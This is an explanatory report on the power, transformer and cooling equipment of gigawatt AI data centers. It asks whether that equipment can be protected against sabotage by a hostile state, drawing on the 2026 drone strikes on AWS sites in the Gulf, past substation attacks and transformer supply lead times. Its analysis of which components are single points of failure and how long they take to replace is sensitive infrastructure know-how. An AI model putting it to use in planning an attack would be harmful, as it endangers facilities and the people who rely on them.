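# Protecting the Power Supply, Transformers and Cooling of AI Data Centers

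## What does a gigawatt AI data center draw from outside its walls?

An AI data center is a group of buildings full of specialized computer chips that companies use to train and run artificial intelligence models. The largest now draw about a gigawatt of electricity, enough for a city. That power comes in over transmission lines and through transformers the size of a house, and it leaves as heat through rows of coolers, most of them outdoors. A government that feared losing an AI race might try to disable the leader's data centers, and analysts often say power and cooling are the vulnerable part. Jason Vogt and Nina Kollars, writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, describe data centers as large, fixed, costly sites whose dependence on local power, water and data lines gives an attacker more targets. The question is whether a company or a government can protect that equipment against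 a hostile state, and how much money, construction time and computing performance the protection would require.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named the threat Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. They model it on nuclear deterrence. A state that makes an aggressive bid to dominate AI alone must expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds, and that expectation should discourage every state from trying. The sabotage they describe ranges from hidden tampering to open cyberattacks and, at the extreme, missile strikes, and the targets include chip-cooling systems and nearby power plants. They think this mutual vulnerability already exists, because no defense now protects an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles, and burying one would add years of construction and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars. They also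 advise against fortification, since even a rumor of it could alarm a rival. Other analysts dispute parts of the argument, but most of it rests on the engineering claim that the owners of a large AI project cannot protect it well enough to matter.

### An example campus, and the units that describe it

This section's example is an imaginary campus that draws 1 gigawatt (GW) from the grid. A campus is one AI data center site with all its buildings, substations, generators and cooling plant. Watts measure how much energy is used each second. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, roughly the demand of 750 to 1,000 American homes, and a gigawatt is 1,000 MW.

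Companies sometimes announce a data center's capacity as the power that reaches the computers (IT power) and sometimes as the power of the whole site. The ratio of site power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness, or PUE. The research group Epoch AI estimates the size of data centers from satellite images and permits, and its *Methodology* assumes a PUE at peak load of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. At a PUE of 1.25, the example campus would deliver 800 MW to its computers, and the other 200 MW would go to cooling, electrical losses and lighting.

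Voltage is the electrical pressure that drives current through a wire. Power depends on voltage times current, so a line can carry the same power with less current if the voltage is higher. The heat wasted in a wire rises with the square of the current, so ten times the voltage means a tenth of the current and a hundredth of the loss. On an ordinary three-wire alternating-current line at 345,000 volts (345 kV), the example campus needs about 1,760 amperes in each wire. At 480 volts, a common level inside American buildings, it would need nearly 1.3 million. Utilities therefore move bulk power at hundreds of kilovolts, and the voltage comes down in stages as the power approaches the chips.

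Transformer makers rate their products in megavolt-amperes (MVA) rather than megawatts. In an alternating-current system, the voltage and current can fall slightly out of step, and part of the current then delivers no net energy. It still heats the windings, so the transformer has to be large enough to carry it. The power factor is the share of the MVA that does useful work. At a power factor of 0.95, a 300 MVA transformer carries 300 × 0.95 = 285 MW. The example campus needs 1,000 ÷ 285 ≈ 3.5 transformers, rounded up to four.

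### From the transmission line to the rack

A generator step-up transformer at a power plant raises the plant's output to transmission voltage, and a transmission line carries it to the campus substation. A substation is a yard or building where electricity changes voltage and where operators switch it between lines. The incoming wires connect first to the switchgear, which includes breakers that interrupt the current within a fraction of a second during a short circuit and switches that isolate equipment so that a crew can work on it safely.

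The power then passes through large power transformers, meaning units of about 100 MVA or more. Alternating current in one copper coil creates a changing magnetic field in a steel core, and the field drives a current in a second coil. The ratio of turns in the two coils sets the ratio of their voltages. The coils sit in a tank of oil, which insulates them and carries their heat to radiators on the outside. Each transformer weighs hundreds of tonnes. Manufacturers usually build them to order, and the lead time, from order to delivery, can be years. On the example campus, four of these transformers lower the voltage from 345 kV to 34.5 kV.

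At that level, called medium voltage, the power splits into many branches. Burns & McDonnell (2023) describes a much smaller data center that the engineering firm built in Temple, Texas. Its substation steps 138 kV down to 34 kV and feeds 18 lineups of switchgear, 100 local transformers and 100 switchboards, grouped in 11 loops. In a loop, power can generally reach a transformer from either side, so a single failed cable need not cut it off. The local transformers lower the voltage to a few hundred volts. If each served 2.5 MW, the example campus would need 400 of them.

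Electricity passes through an uninterruptible power supply before it reaches the computers. This is a bank of batteries with electronics that take over the moment the incoming supply fails. The batteries typically last minutes, long enough for backup generators to start. Ride-through is the time that equipment keeps working after it loses power or cooling. Backup generators traditionally could meet a data center's full peak demand, but Epoch AI finds that some sites have well below that capacity, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI data centers.

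The power finally reaches the racks, which are cabinets of servers. Power supplies in each rack convert alternating current to the low-voltage direct current that chips use. According to the Modern War Institute, a rack of AI chips can need over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 15 for a rack of conventional servers. At 100 kilowatts per rack, the 800 MW of computing on the example campus would fill 8,000 racks.

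The gigawatt passes through four large transformers, then about 400 small ones, then thousands of racks. Losing a small transformer affects part of one hall, but losing a large one removes 285 MW of capacity, and the campus cannot buy a replacement off the shelf.

### From the chip back to the open air

Nearly all of the 1 GW that enters the campus has to leave it as heat. Chips do no mechanical work and store no energy, so the electricity they use becomes heat in the room, apart from a tiny fraction that leaves as light in optical cables. The electricity used by pumps, fans, lights and power supplies also ends up as heat. The cooling loops don't carry all of this heat, because outdoor equipment releases much of its own directly into the air. Epoch AI therefore puts a site's total cooling capacity between its IT power and its total power, which is between 800 MW and 1 GW for the example campus.

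In newer designs, the heat first moves into liquid. Coolant flows through fine channels in a metal plate on each chip, then to a heat exchanger, where its heat passes through thin metal walls into a separate loop of water that serves the whole building. A hall with 25 MW of computers needs about 600 liters of water per second if the water warms by 10 °C on the way through, and electric pumps have to keep it moving.

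The building loop then carries the heat outdoors for what engineers call heat rejection, passing it to outside air, water or ground. Two kinds of machine do most of this work:

- An air-cooled chiller is a large refrigerator. A compressor circulates a refrigerant that takes heat out of the water, and fans blow outside air across coils to carry that heat away. It needs a good deal of electricity and almost no water.
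- A cooling tower lets some of the water evaporate, which takes less electricity but requires a constant supply of fresh water, in the largest cases millions of gallons a day.

A campus that loses its electricity loses its cooling too, unless generators or batteries also power the pumps and fans.

Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one Google data center building in Nebraska. Each has two fans 5.5 meters across, and together the towers remove about 210 MW of heat. At 30 MW per tower, the example campus would need around thirty. Machines this large do not fit indoors easily. When Epoch AI's analysts search satellite images for AI data centers, they look for cooling units around or on top of a building, backup generators in rows along its sides, and a substation nearby. Substations are usually uncovered in the United States but often enclosed in a rectangular building in China.

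### Two campuses in 2026

The real campus most like the example is in Abilene, Texas, and serves OpenAI as part of its Stargate program. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that all eight buildings were running by November 2026, with 824 MW of IT power and about 1.2 GW for the whole site. Each building has four halls around a central utility hall, and each hall holds up to 500 racks and 25 MW of computing, according to ENR's trade-press article *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*.

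Abilene connects to the Texas grid through two substations, one of 200 MW at 138 kV and one of 1 GW at 345 kV. Mortenson's *Abilene Data Center Development*, the contractor's own description, lists five main power transformers for the larger substation and mentions a spare that is already connected and in service. Mortenson does not publish their ratings, but the number is consistent with the calculation above of four to carry a gigawatt and one more. Crews began work on this 12.5-acre yard in the second quarter of 2025 and had it fully energized by March 10, 2026. They did this so quickly by installing temporary transformers in three of the five positions while the permanent ones were still on order. They expected to finish replacing the temporary units in October 2026.

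The builders also added a gas-fired power plant to the campus because the older substation could not supply the enlarged project. ENR puts the plant's capacity at 340 MW, while Crusoe, which developed the buildings, puts it at 350 MW. Crusoe's *An inside look at the Abilene AI data center* (2025) says the turbines will eventually serve as backup in place of diesel generators. For cooling, Crusoe chose closed water loops and air-cooled chillers, accepting higher costs to avoid evaporating water in a dry region.

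Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana is larger and at an earlier stage. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* gives a requested grid load of 1.8 GW and an expected start date of January 2028 for the first phase. The supply arrangements are public because Entergy Louisiana, a regulated utility, needed approval for them. Its *Joint Motion for Approval of Settlement Pursuant to Rule 57* (2025) describes 500 kV lines to a utility substation, where transformers reduce the voltage to 230 kV, and eight 230 kV lines from there to six substations on Meta's land. The utility's substation alone covers about 55 acres, according to Entergy Louisiana. A related upgrade elsewhere in the state requires a single 1,200 MVA transformer, equal in capacity to all four of the example's transformers combined.

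Louisiana regulators approved three gas plants of 754 MW each for the project in August 2025, at a cost of $3.2 billion, according to S&P Global's *Louisiana regulators approve new Entergy infrastructure for $10 bil Meta data center* (2025). In March 2026 Meta agreed to finance seven more. Together the ten plants would supply 7.5 GW and increase Louisiana's generating capacity by more than 30%, according to Fortune (2026). In August 2026 the additional 5.2 GW still awaited state approval, according to S&P Global. Under the settlement, the first three plants count as resources for all of Entergy Louisiana's customers. The utility sells their output into the regional market, and one of the three is in a different part of the state. They are therefore not on-site generation in the usual sense of power made at the campus for the campus.

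Other developers have chosen different power sources. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) lists seven American sites in the program: three plan to rely on the grid, two on on-site gas alone, one (Abilene) on both, and one on on-site power of a type not yet disclosed. Speed explains much of the interest in gas. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025) reports that, as of December 2025, every major AI cluster except those of Elon Musk's company xAI ran on grid power. But it also reports that new grid connections had become so slow that developers were building their own power plants to start sooner, often intending to keep them as backup once the grid connection arrived.

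### Who owns which part

A utility normally owns the transmission lines and the high-voltage yard where they meet. The data center's owner or landlord normally owns everything from the point of delivery inward: medium-voltage switchgear, local transformers, batteries, backup generators and coolers. Either side may own the large power transformers, and at Hyperion each side seems to own some. The utility builds the substation that steps 500 kV down to 230 kV. *Louisiana Greenlights Massive Power Projects for Meta Data Center* (Broehl, 2025) describes the six substations on Meta's land as customer-owned, while Entergy Louisiana describes them in its filing only as customer-funded.

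Meta pays the full cost of the utility infrastructure that connects and serves the campus, according to Louisiana Economic Development, a state agency. Customers usually make such payments through a contribution in aid of construction, in which the customer pays for the work, the utility owns the result, and other customers aren't billed for it. The developer of a planned 1 GW campus in Texas has made the same kind of payment, ENR reports.

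At Abilene, responsibility is divided among more companies. According to TechRepublic's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*, Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, and Crusoe builds the data center. Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. A hostile state would presumably be trying to stop OpenAI's work, but this arrangement leaves OpenAI several contracts away from any decision about a wall around a transformer. A company in that position can pay for protection, but it needs its landlord and the utility to agree to build it. A utility that answers to a state regulator for household bills would probably want the customer to pay for all of it.

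### Hardening, burial and duplication

Hardening means protecting equipment so it can survive an attack where it stands, using walls, shelters, wider spacing or active defenses such as systems that shoot down drones. It changes little of the electrical design. A transformer behind a wall works as before if air still reaches its radiators, though a crew must also be able to get it out for replacement. Coolers are harder to enclose because they work by moving outside air.

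Data center equipment can be buried in anything from a shallow concrete vault to a deep tunnel. Rock and soil protect it better than a wall does, but a buried gigawatt campus produces as much heat as one on the surface and still has to release it into the air, water or ground outside.

Duplication means planning for the loss of some equipment by keeping spare units, extra grid connections, or a second site that can take over the work. Engineers use N for the number of units that the load requires, which is four for the example campus. With only four transformers, the loss of one leaves 855 MW, so the campus would have to shed about 15% of its load but could keep running. N+1 means five transformers, so any one can fail without the campus shedding load. 2N means two complete sets, or eight transformers. These counts assume that units fail one at a time and for unrelated reasons, which is reasonable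 for worn insulation or a manufacturing defect. But an attack or a large fire can disable several neighboring units together, which is called a common-cause failure, and a fifth transformer in the same yard may be lost along with the other four.

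## What has happened when a site lost power or was struck?

Common-cause failures have already happened at data centers and substations. In March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf, and groups of buildings that Amazon had designed to back each other up went out of service together. Attacks have disabled substations in California and North Carolina, and an accidental fire disabled one in London.

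Each of these cases has two recovery times, one for restoring power or computing to customers and one for repairing or replacing the damaged equipment. Operators can sometimes restore service within hours by routing around the damage.

| Case | What was lost | Return of service | Full repair | What set the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, UAE, 2026 | Two of three zones at first; all three affected by September | Most customers moved to other regions | Unfinished after six months | Structural, electrical and water damage, during a war |
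| Amazon, Bahrain, 2026 | One zone, then the whole region | Most customers moved to other regions | Unfinished; next update due in early 2027 | Damage in several zones, during a war |
| Metcalf, California, 2013 | 17 transformers | No major outage | 27 days | Transformer repairs |
| Moore County, North Carolina, 2022 | Two substations, about 45,000 customers | Up to four days | Emergency repairs took the same four days | No other route for the power |
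| North Hyde, London, 2025 | One substation, about 70,000 customers and Heathrow Airport | Within a day | Well after service returned | Switching to other supplies |

### Amazon's data centers in the Gulf

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, groups its data centers into regions. *Iran's revenge* (Chan, 2026) explains that each region has at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centers. AWS keeps the zones physically apart but within 100 kilometers of each other, so that data can pass between them quickly. If one zone fails, the others are supposed to take over its work. This arrangement suits the accidents that data centers usually have, such as a fire or a local power failure.

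AWS first reported a localized power problem in one zone of its UAE region at 4:51 a.m. Pacific time on March 1, according to IsDown's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). Objects had struck the data center and started a fire. Morocco World News reports that fire crews shut off both the building's power and its generators while they fought it. Backup power could not help because the crews needed all electricity in the building off.

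Drones directly hit two AWS facilities in the UAE, and another landed close enough to a facility in Bahrain to damage it. AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. According to The Stack, AWS took nearly 36 hours after its first report of disruption to confirm that drones were responsible. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* describes the strikes as probably the first publicly confirmed case of a large American cloud company's data center being hit in combat.

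AWS wrote in an early March update, reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident*, that two of its three UAE zones were badly impaired. The third kept running, but some of its services faltered because they depended on the other two. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* says that losing two zones at once broke the standard recovery plans, which rely on the surviving zones. Customers who had followed the usual advice to spread their systems over several zones were therefore still exposed unless they also kept backups in another region. Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank's app and digital platform went down during the disruption, though the bank did not name AWS as the cause.

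AWS's estimates of the repair time grew. On March 2 it expected recovery to take at least a day, because it first had to assess the buildings, the power supply and the safety of the site, according to Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026). By April 30 it expected restoration in both countries to take several months, according to Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*. On September 15, more than six months after the strikes, it told customers that some of their data was permanently lost.

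That last announcement covered the whole Bahrain region and one UAE zone. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) quotes AWS as saying it could not restore anything held only in those places. AWS said the damage in Bahrain had spread over several zones and exceeded what its services are designed to withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). It was still working on the other two UAE zones and replacing damaged infrastructure there, and it promised news in the coming months. One of those two was the zone that had been operating normally in early March, but by September AWS counted it among the affected zones, according to the update reproduced in StatusGator's *Minor Amazon Web Services outage*. AWS said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027.

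Press reports have made stronger claims than AWS. Arab News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centers* (2026) describes several sites in Bahrain and one in the UAE as impossible to restart. AWS's statement is about access to data and resources, and a company can rebuild a data center even if everything stored there is lost. The six months is therefore a minimum for the repair, and nobody outside Amazon can yet say how long it will take.

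It is also unclear how much of the delay the original strikes caused. Bahrain lost a second zone some weeks later, on about March 24 according to a customer's log on IsDown, or in April according to Markovic. Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* covers a reported strike there in early April, on which Amazon declined to comment. On July 21 Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of its armed forces, announced that its cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. Kamiar (2026), in *Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, found no response from Amazon or from Bahraini or American officials. As BTW Media's *IRGC claims cruise missiles destroyed AWS Bahrain infrastructure* points out, the region was already down, so a successful strike would not have caused a new outage. It could still have prolonged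 the repair.

Money was probably not the main limit on repairs, since Amazon planned $220 billion of capital spending in 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*). AWS has not published a breakdown of the damage to buildings, power equipment, cooling plant and servers, or said how long it has waited for any particular machine. It may also have been reluctant to put new equipment in a building that Iran might hit again. We therefore cannot tell from this case how long it takes to repair power or cooling equipment alone.

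AWS says most customers re-established their operations in other regions by restoring backups or copying data they could still reach. Some customers could not do this. MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026), a database company's notice to its customers, describes workloads in Bahrain that were not running and that nobody could move elsewhere. MongoDB marked the incident as resolved on September 3 to tidy its status page, but said in the same notice that the problem was continuing.

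According to the Modern War Institute article, an attack damaged Oracle's data center in Dubai a month after the Amazon strikes. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Iran says it has struck Oracle data center in Dubai*, the claim came from the Revolutionary Guard, and Dubai's government quickly denied it. With no confirmed outage or repair time, the case provides little evidence about recovery.

The strikes may also have delayed planned computing capacity. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that it would take part in a planned 5 GW data center complex in the UAE, where it was expected to use about 1 GW. More than a year later nobody had signed a lease, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*, which draws on reporting by The Wall Street Journal. The war is a plausible cause, but large leases stall for many other reasons too.

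### Substations in California, North Carolina and London

Power companies have more experience than cloud companies of losing large outdoor equipment. The best-known American case is the April 2013 attack on Pacific Gas and Electric's Metcalf substation near San Jose, California, where unidentified gunmen did more than $15 million of damage to the site, hitting 17 transformers. Grid operators rerouted power around the substation and asked nearby power plants to generate more, and there was no major blackout. The utility took 27 days to bring the substation back into operation.

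Power effectively returned to normal at once, but restoring the Metcalf yard took 27 days. No manufacturer could have built a large power transformer to order in that time, so the crews must have relied on repairs and whatever spares were at hand. Metcalf is therefore good evidence for how fast a utility can repair damaged transformers. A campus owner also has to plan for transformers that are beyond repair, and Metcalf is poor evidence for that case.

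On December 3, 2022, gunfire disabled two Duke Energy substations in Moore County, North Carolina, and about 45,000 customers lost power. Duke could not route electricity around the damage, as utilities often can after a storm, so customers had to wait until crews repaired or replaced enough equipment. The last of them got their power back on December 7.

Four days is still short, and the small load helps explain why. If all 45,000 customers were ordinary homes, they would have drawn about 45 to 60 MW, at 750 to 1,000 homes per megawatt. A substation for that load can use smaller transformers than a gigawatt campus does, and a utility is more likely to have smaller ones in stock. The effect of an attack also depends heavily on the surrounding grid. Metcalf was a much more important substation, but its customers barely noticed the attack because the grid could deliver power by other routes.

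Late on March 20, 2025, a transformer failed and started an accidental fire at the North Hyde substation in west London, putting the whole substation out of service. About 70,000 customers lost power, and Heathrow Airport closed for most of the following day, disrupting more than 1,300 flights. In its final report in July 2025, Britain's National Energy System Operator traced the failure to moisture that had most likely entered the transformer's insulated connection to the high-voltage supply. Tests had shown raised moisture in 2018, but the grid company had not done the required maintenance.

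Heathrow had working connections to two other substations, but it closed because its internal network could not switch the critical loads to them automatically. Staff had to reconfigure the network and then restart and test the airport's systems, which took ten hours or more. Some flights resumed that evening, and the airport ran a full schedule the next day, long before anyone could have replaced the burned transformer.

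The owner of an AI campus could make the same mistake, paying for a second grid connection and discovering only during an outage that it cannot supply half of the buildings without hours of manual switching. The batteries would last only minutes, so the computers would stop. A ten-hour outage would matter far less to an AI project than to an airport, because a model in training can restart from its last saved copy, and a rival state trying to win a race would need to cause a delay of months.

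### An estimate from former special forces operators

None of these cases involved a large AI data center. The closest thing to direct evidence about one is *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025), a security assessment by Gladstone AI, which advises on AI and national security. Harris and Harris interviewed more than 100 specialists over a year, including former special forces operators, intelligence professionals and executives who design and build data centers. In November 2024 they joined a team of former special forces and intelligence personnel on a visit to a data center that housed AI chips for a large cloud company. They later spoke to people responsible for security at other such sites.

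One of the former operators judged that a strike costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility. The report puts the cost of such attacks at up to $30,000 and the value of the facility at more than $2 billion. Asked how long it would take to get back online, the site's head of security said, "A year? Six months at least." According to the report, many critical components are on back-order for several years, though special government powers could shorten the wait considerably.

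This informed opinion deserves some weight. The head of security had reason to know the site and no obvious motive to exaggerate its weakness to visitors. The former operators had experience attacking comparable facilities. The estimate of six months to a year is also compatible with what later happened in the Gulf, although the damage there was of a different kind.

But nobody outside the project can check the estimate. The authors understandably removed the name of the component, the method and most of the security chief's explanation from the published text. A reader can't tell whether the whole facility would have been down for six months or whether part of it could have restarted within days on temporary equipment. It is also unclear whether the security chief was relying on a supplier's quotation or guessing. The estimate came from one person at one site, who was asked about a hypothetical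 attack. The authors were also arguing for a large government effort to secure AI data centers, and the most alarming figures support that argument.

Harris and Harris also report that, according to one operator, simple and cheap additions to the site could block the lowest-cost versions of the attack. An attacker would then have to spend more and take greater risks. But Harris and Harris say the team found other serious weaknesses, and they do not claim that the same additions would deal with those.

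The comparison between $30,000 and $2 billion sets the cost of an attack against the price of the whole facility, most of which would survive. If the facility has a useful life of five years and the attack leaves its computers intact, six months of idleness would waste a tenth of that life, worth about $200 million, and repairs would add to the loss. That is still thousands of times the cost of the attack. But an owner deciding how much to spend on protection should start from the $200 million, multiplied by the chance of an attack, and then add whatever the lost time is worth in a race.

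### How far the cases apply to a gigawatt campus

Amazon does not publish the size of its Gulf data centers. If a typical one draws 100 MW, the example campus is ten times as large, which has both advantages and disadvantages for its owner.

A larger campus has more buildings, so a strike on one would remove a smaller share of the computing. Abilene, for instance, would still have seven of its eight buildings. The high-voltage equipment is much more concentrated. If a fire or an attack disabled two of the example campus's four large transformers, the other two could carry 570 MW, or 57% of the load. If the whole yard shut down, as at North Hyde, the campus would have only its backup generation, which might not cover the full load.

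Rerouting power also gets harder as sites get larger. The grid around Metcalf could take over because it had spare lines and power plants that could produce more. A gigawatt is roughly twenty times the estimated load in Moore County, and a rural grid may have no other path that could carry it. Large computing workloads are also harder to move. AWS's customers could move because other regions had room for them, but a project that uses a gigawatt of specialized chips would need a comparable number free elsewhere. Justin Copie, who runs an AWS partner company, told Haranas that computing capacity was already scarce. Losing data should be a smaller problem if the developer keeps copies of its models at another site.

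Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor who has studied drone warfare in Ukraine, told DefenseScoop that Iran used its drones mainly to frighten the region and cause economic harm. A state that wanted to halt one AI project would care more about how long the damage lasted, and it could strike again during the repairs. A determined rival might therefore cause a longer delay than the Gulf strikes did. But the delay might be shorter at a campus in the United States or China, where repair crews would probably not be working under months of missile and drone attacks, and where an attacker would face a much greater risk of war.

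The Gulf sites also had little protection against strikes. Chan describes guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are meant to keep out intruders. Ukraine's experience is a better test of whether hardening works, because it has built shelters around some of its transformers.

Accidents, which will remain more common than attacks, are another source of information about repair times. *Number of data center fires and power failures has doubled since 2024*, an article in the trade publication DCD, cites the Energy Incident Register for that increase. The number of data centers has also grown since 2024, so a doubling of incidents does not mean that any one site has become twice as likely to fail. An owner worried about sabotage would learn more from how long each site took to replace each type of equipment it lost. For large transformers, that time depends mostly on the factories that make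 them.

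## Why does a large transformer take years to replace?

A factory needs about a year to build a large power transformer after the buyer approves the drawings. American buyers in 2026 wait about two and a half years on average and sometimes four, mostly because other orders are ahead of theirs. An AI company or its government could reduce the time spent in the queue much more than the time spent on construction.

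### How factories build a large transformer

In each of the example campus's 345-to-34.5 kV transformers, the high-voltage coil has ten times as many turns of copper as the low-voltage coil, if both sides are wired the same way. At full load, each incoming wire carries about 500 amperes and each outgoing wire about 5,000. A good transformer of this size loses perhaps half a percent of the power as heat. That is about 1.4 MW, as much as a thousand homes use, and the transformer has to shed that heat throughout a design life of 35 to 40 years.

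The core is made of grain-oriented electrical steel, an alloy of iron with about 3% silicon. Steelmakers roll and heat it so that its crystals line up in one direction, which makes it very easy to magnetize in that direction. This saves energy because the magnetic field in an American transformer reverses 120 times a second, and each reversal wastes a little. Workers cut the steel into sheets about a quarter of a millimeter thick, with an insulating coating, and stack thousands of them, because the changing field would drive large stray currents through a solid block and overheat it.

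Other workers wrap copper conductor in paper and wind it into coils, largely by hand. They add spacers of dense cardboard to hold the turns apart and leave channels for oil. A small mistake can cause the insulation to break down years later, so winders need long training. Manufacturers told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council, a group of executives and officials who advise the US president, that a lack of workers is one of the largest obstacles to expansion. The council's *Addressing the Critical Shortage of Power Transformers* (2024) adds that some factories are in rural areas with few people to hire.

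A transformer's paper and cardboard insulation absorbs water from the air and can fail when damp, as it did at London's North Hyde substation. After fitting the coils onto the core, workers dry the assembly in a vacuum oven, which can take days or weeks. They then seal it in its tank and fill the tank with tens of thousands of liters of oil, also under vacuum, so that no air bubbles remain.

Engineers test the finished unit at voltages well above normal, including pulses that imitate lightning. If it fails, workers may have to drain the oil, open the tank and repeat weeks or months of work. A factory has only a few large ovens and test bays, so one failed unit can delay the orders behind it.

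Delivery is slow too. The largest units weigh as much as 400 US tons (about 360 tonnes), according to Fortune's *America’s grid upgrade hinges on a 400-ton machine designed in the 1800s* (2026). Crews drain the oil and take off the radiators, but the core and coils have to travel in one piece. The heaviest loads go on special rail cars or slow road trailers with dozens of wheels, along routes where engineers have checked the bridges. At the substation, another crew spends several weeks refitting the outside parts, refilling the oil and repeating some of the tests.

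### Why one site can rarely use another's transformer

A replacement has to match the old unit's input and output voltages. Abilene's main transformers take in 345 kV and Hyperion's 500 kV, so neither campus could use the other's. The replacement also needs a suitable impedance, which measures how much a transformer limits the current in a short circuit. When two transformers run in parallel, the one with lower impedance takes more than its share of the load and can overheat. A transformer that matches electrically may still be too heavy for the foundation or have its connections in the wrong place. A unit built for one high-voltage system would rarely fit another without changes, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Unnoticed Component That Could Cripple America’s Grid*.

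Some of the variety in transformer designs is unavoidable, but much of it exists because individual utilities habitually write their own specifications. Custom designs make production harder to automate. One large manufacturer told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council that standard designs could significantly raise output at its existing plants. The owner of several AI campuses has more freedom to standardize than an old utility, because it can order the same transformer for every new site that connects at the same voltage.

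### Lead times and prices

Most published lead times come from one consulting firm, Wood Mackenzie. *Supply shortages and an inflexible market*, by its analysts Chopra and Boucher, gives the averages for 2021 and 2024. *Transformers in 2026*, an article in the trade magazine POWER, reports the firm's survey for the second quarter of 2025. For 2026, the average comes from the Climate Leadership Council's *Grid Supply Chain Security* (2026), and the four-year maximum comes from *Solving the Gridlock*, a policy analysis by the energy research group RMI.

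| Period | Type of unit | Time from order to delivery |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Transformers, average | About 50 weeks |
| 2024 | Transformers, average | 120 weeks |
| 2024 | Large units, full range | 80 to 210 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Power transformers, average | 128 weeks |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Generator step-up transformers, average | 144 weeks |
| 2026 | Transformers, average | 2.5 years (130 weeks) |
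| 2026 | Large units, longest waits | 4 years (208 weeks) |

The longest waits have hardly changed since 2024, when they were already 210 weeks, or about four years. The average wait more than doubled between 2021 and 2024 and has risen only slightly since. Press reports still often describe the four-year wait as a new extreme. For example, ESS News' *US transformer market faces severe supply constraints* cites PwC analysts and says lead times have now stretched to four years.

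Some buyers wait even longer. One American manufacturer told the National Infrastructure Advisory Council in 2024 that new orders would take five years. A representative of the manufacturer Hitachi Energy told Utility Dive that transmission-scale units take three to six years, and that specialized ones take the longest. Some utilities order five years ahead, according to *America Makes The Wrong Steel For Its Transformer Supply Chain* (Alimento, 2026). These early orders can make the queue look longer than it is, because a utility that doesn't want a transformer until 2031 loses nothing by waiting until then.

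The waits grew because demand grew much faster than production. Between 2019 and 2025, American demand rose 116% for substation transformers and 274% for generator step-up transformers, according to the Wood Mackenzie figures in POWER. Step-up demand therefore nearly quadrupled, rather than "nearly tripled" as Fortune's article says. New power plants, data centers and the replacement of old equipment all added to demand.

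POWER reports that prices have also risen since 2019, by 77% for power transformers and 45% for step-up units. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* gives a smaller increase of about 40% between 2020 and 2024 for both large and small units, partly because it adjusts for general inflation.

An AI developer can afford these prices, since a large transformer costs millions of dollars and a gigawatt campus costs tens of billions. ESS News reports that some developers pay a premium for factory slots before they have chosen a site. Yury Dvorkin, who studies the power grid at Johns Hopkins University, says in *US power grid faces looming crisis over energy roadblock* (Trapnell, 2026) that utilities already have to outbid data center developers who pay extra for speed. After an attack, a rich company could probably buy another customer's place in the queue,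 and that customer, perhaps a small utility, would wait longer.

Small distribution transformers, like the 400 on the example campus, are easier to replace because they are lighter and better suited to mass production. But in early 2024 orders took about two years, four times as long as before 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service. By 2025 the supply had improved, and Wood Mackenzie estimated a shortfall of 10% for distribution transformers, compared with 30% for power transformers. It expected three-phase units in ground-level cabinets, which data centers buy in large numbers, to get scarcer.

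### How much of the wait is manufacturing?

Lead time is the time an order waits before the factory starts on it, plus the time to design, build and deliver the transformer. Published averages give only the total, but there are two ways to estimate each part.

By two estimates, more than half of the average 128-week wait for a transformer in 2025 came before manufacturing began. Patrick Tarver, a transformer broker, told POWER that he could deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage class 12 to 14 months (52 to 61 weeks) after the buyer approved the drawings. That leaves 67 to 76 weeks for queueing and design. The second estimate uses the 2021 average wait of about 50 weeks, from before most of the backlog built up, as the manufacturing time, which leaves about 78 weeks.

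Neither figure is precise. The 2021 average covers many kinds of transformer and includes some queueing time. Tarver earns a commission of 12% to 15% on each sale, and POWER notes that his claims are hard to verify. He also argues that there is no real shortage, only utilities that refuse to consider unfamiliar suppliers. RMI partly supports him, saying that some countries have spare factory capacity and that utilities' lists of preferred suppliers can keep new manufacturers out. But these lists exist partly because a transformer that fails after five years is much worse than one that arrives late. An AI company that expects its chips to be obsolete in five years might reasonably accept more of that risk.

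Suppose the example campus loses two of its four large transformers, has no spares, and orders two more of the same design. The manufacturer can reuse the old drawings, so the design work takes almost no time. Crews took 27 days to repair the Metcalf substation, so the work on site might take about four weeks.

- With an ordinary order, the replacement takes 128 weeks for delivery and 4 for installation, or about 30 months.
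- With an order at the front of the queue, it takes 52 to 61 weeks for delivery and 4 for installation, or about 13 to 15 months.

Priority cuts the delay by about half. In the meantime, the campus would run on its two remaining transformers and lose 43% of its power. Over 13 to 15 months, that loss equals shutting down the whole campus for about six months. If all four transformers were lost, the campus would get no grid power for more than a year.

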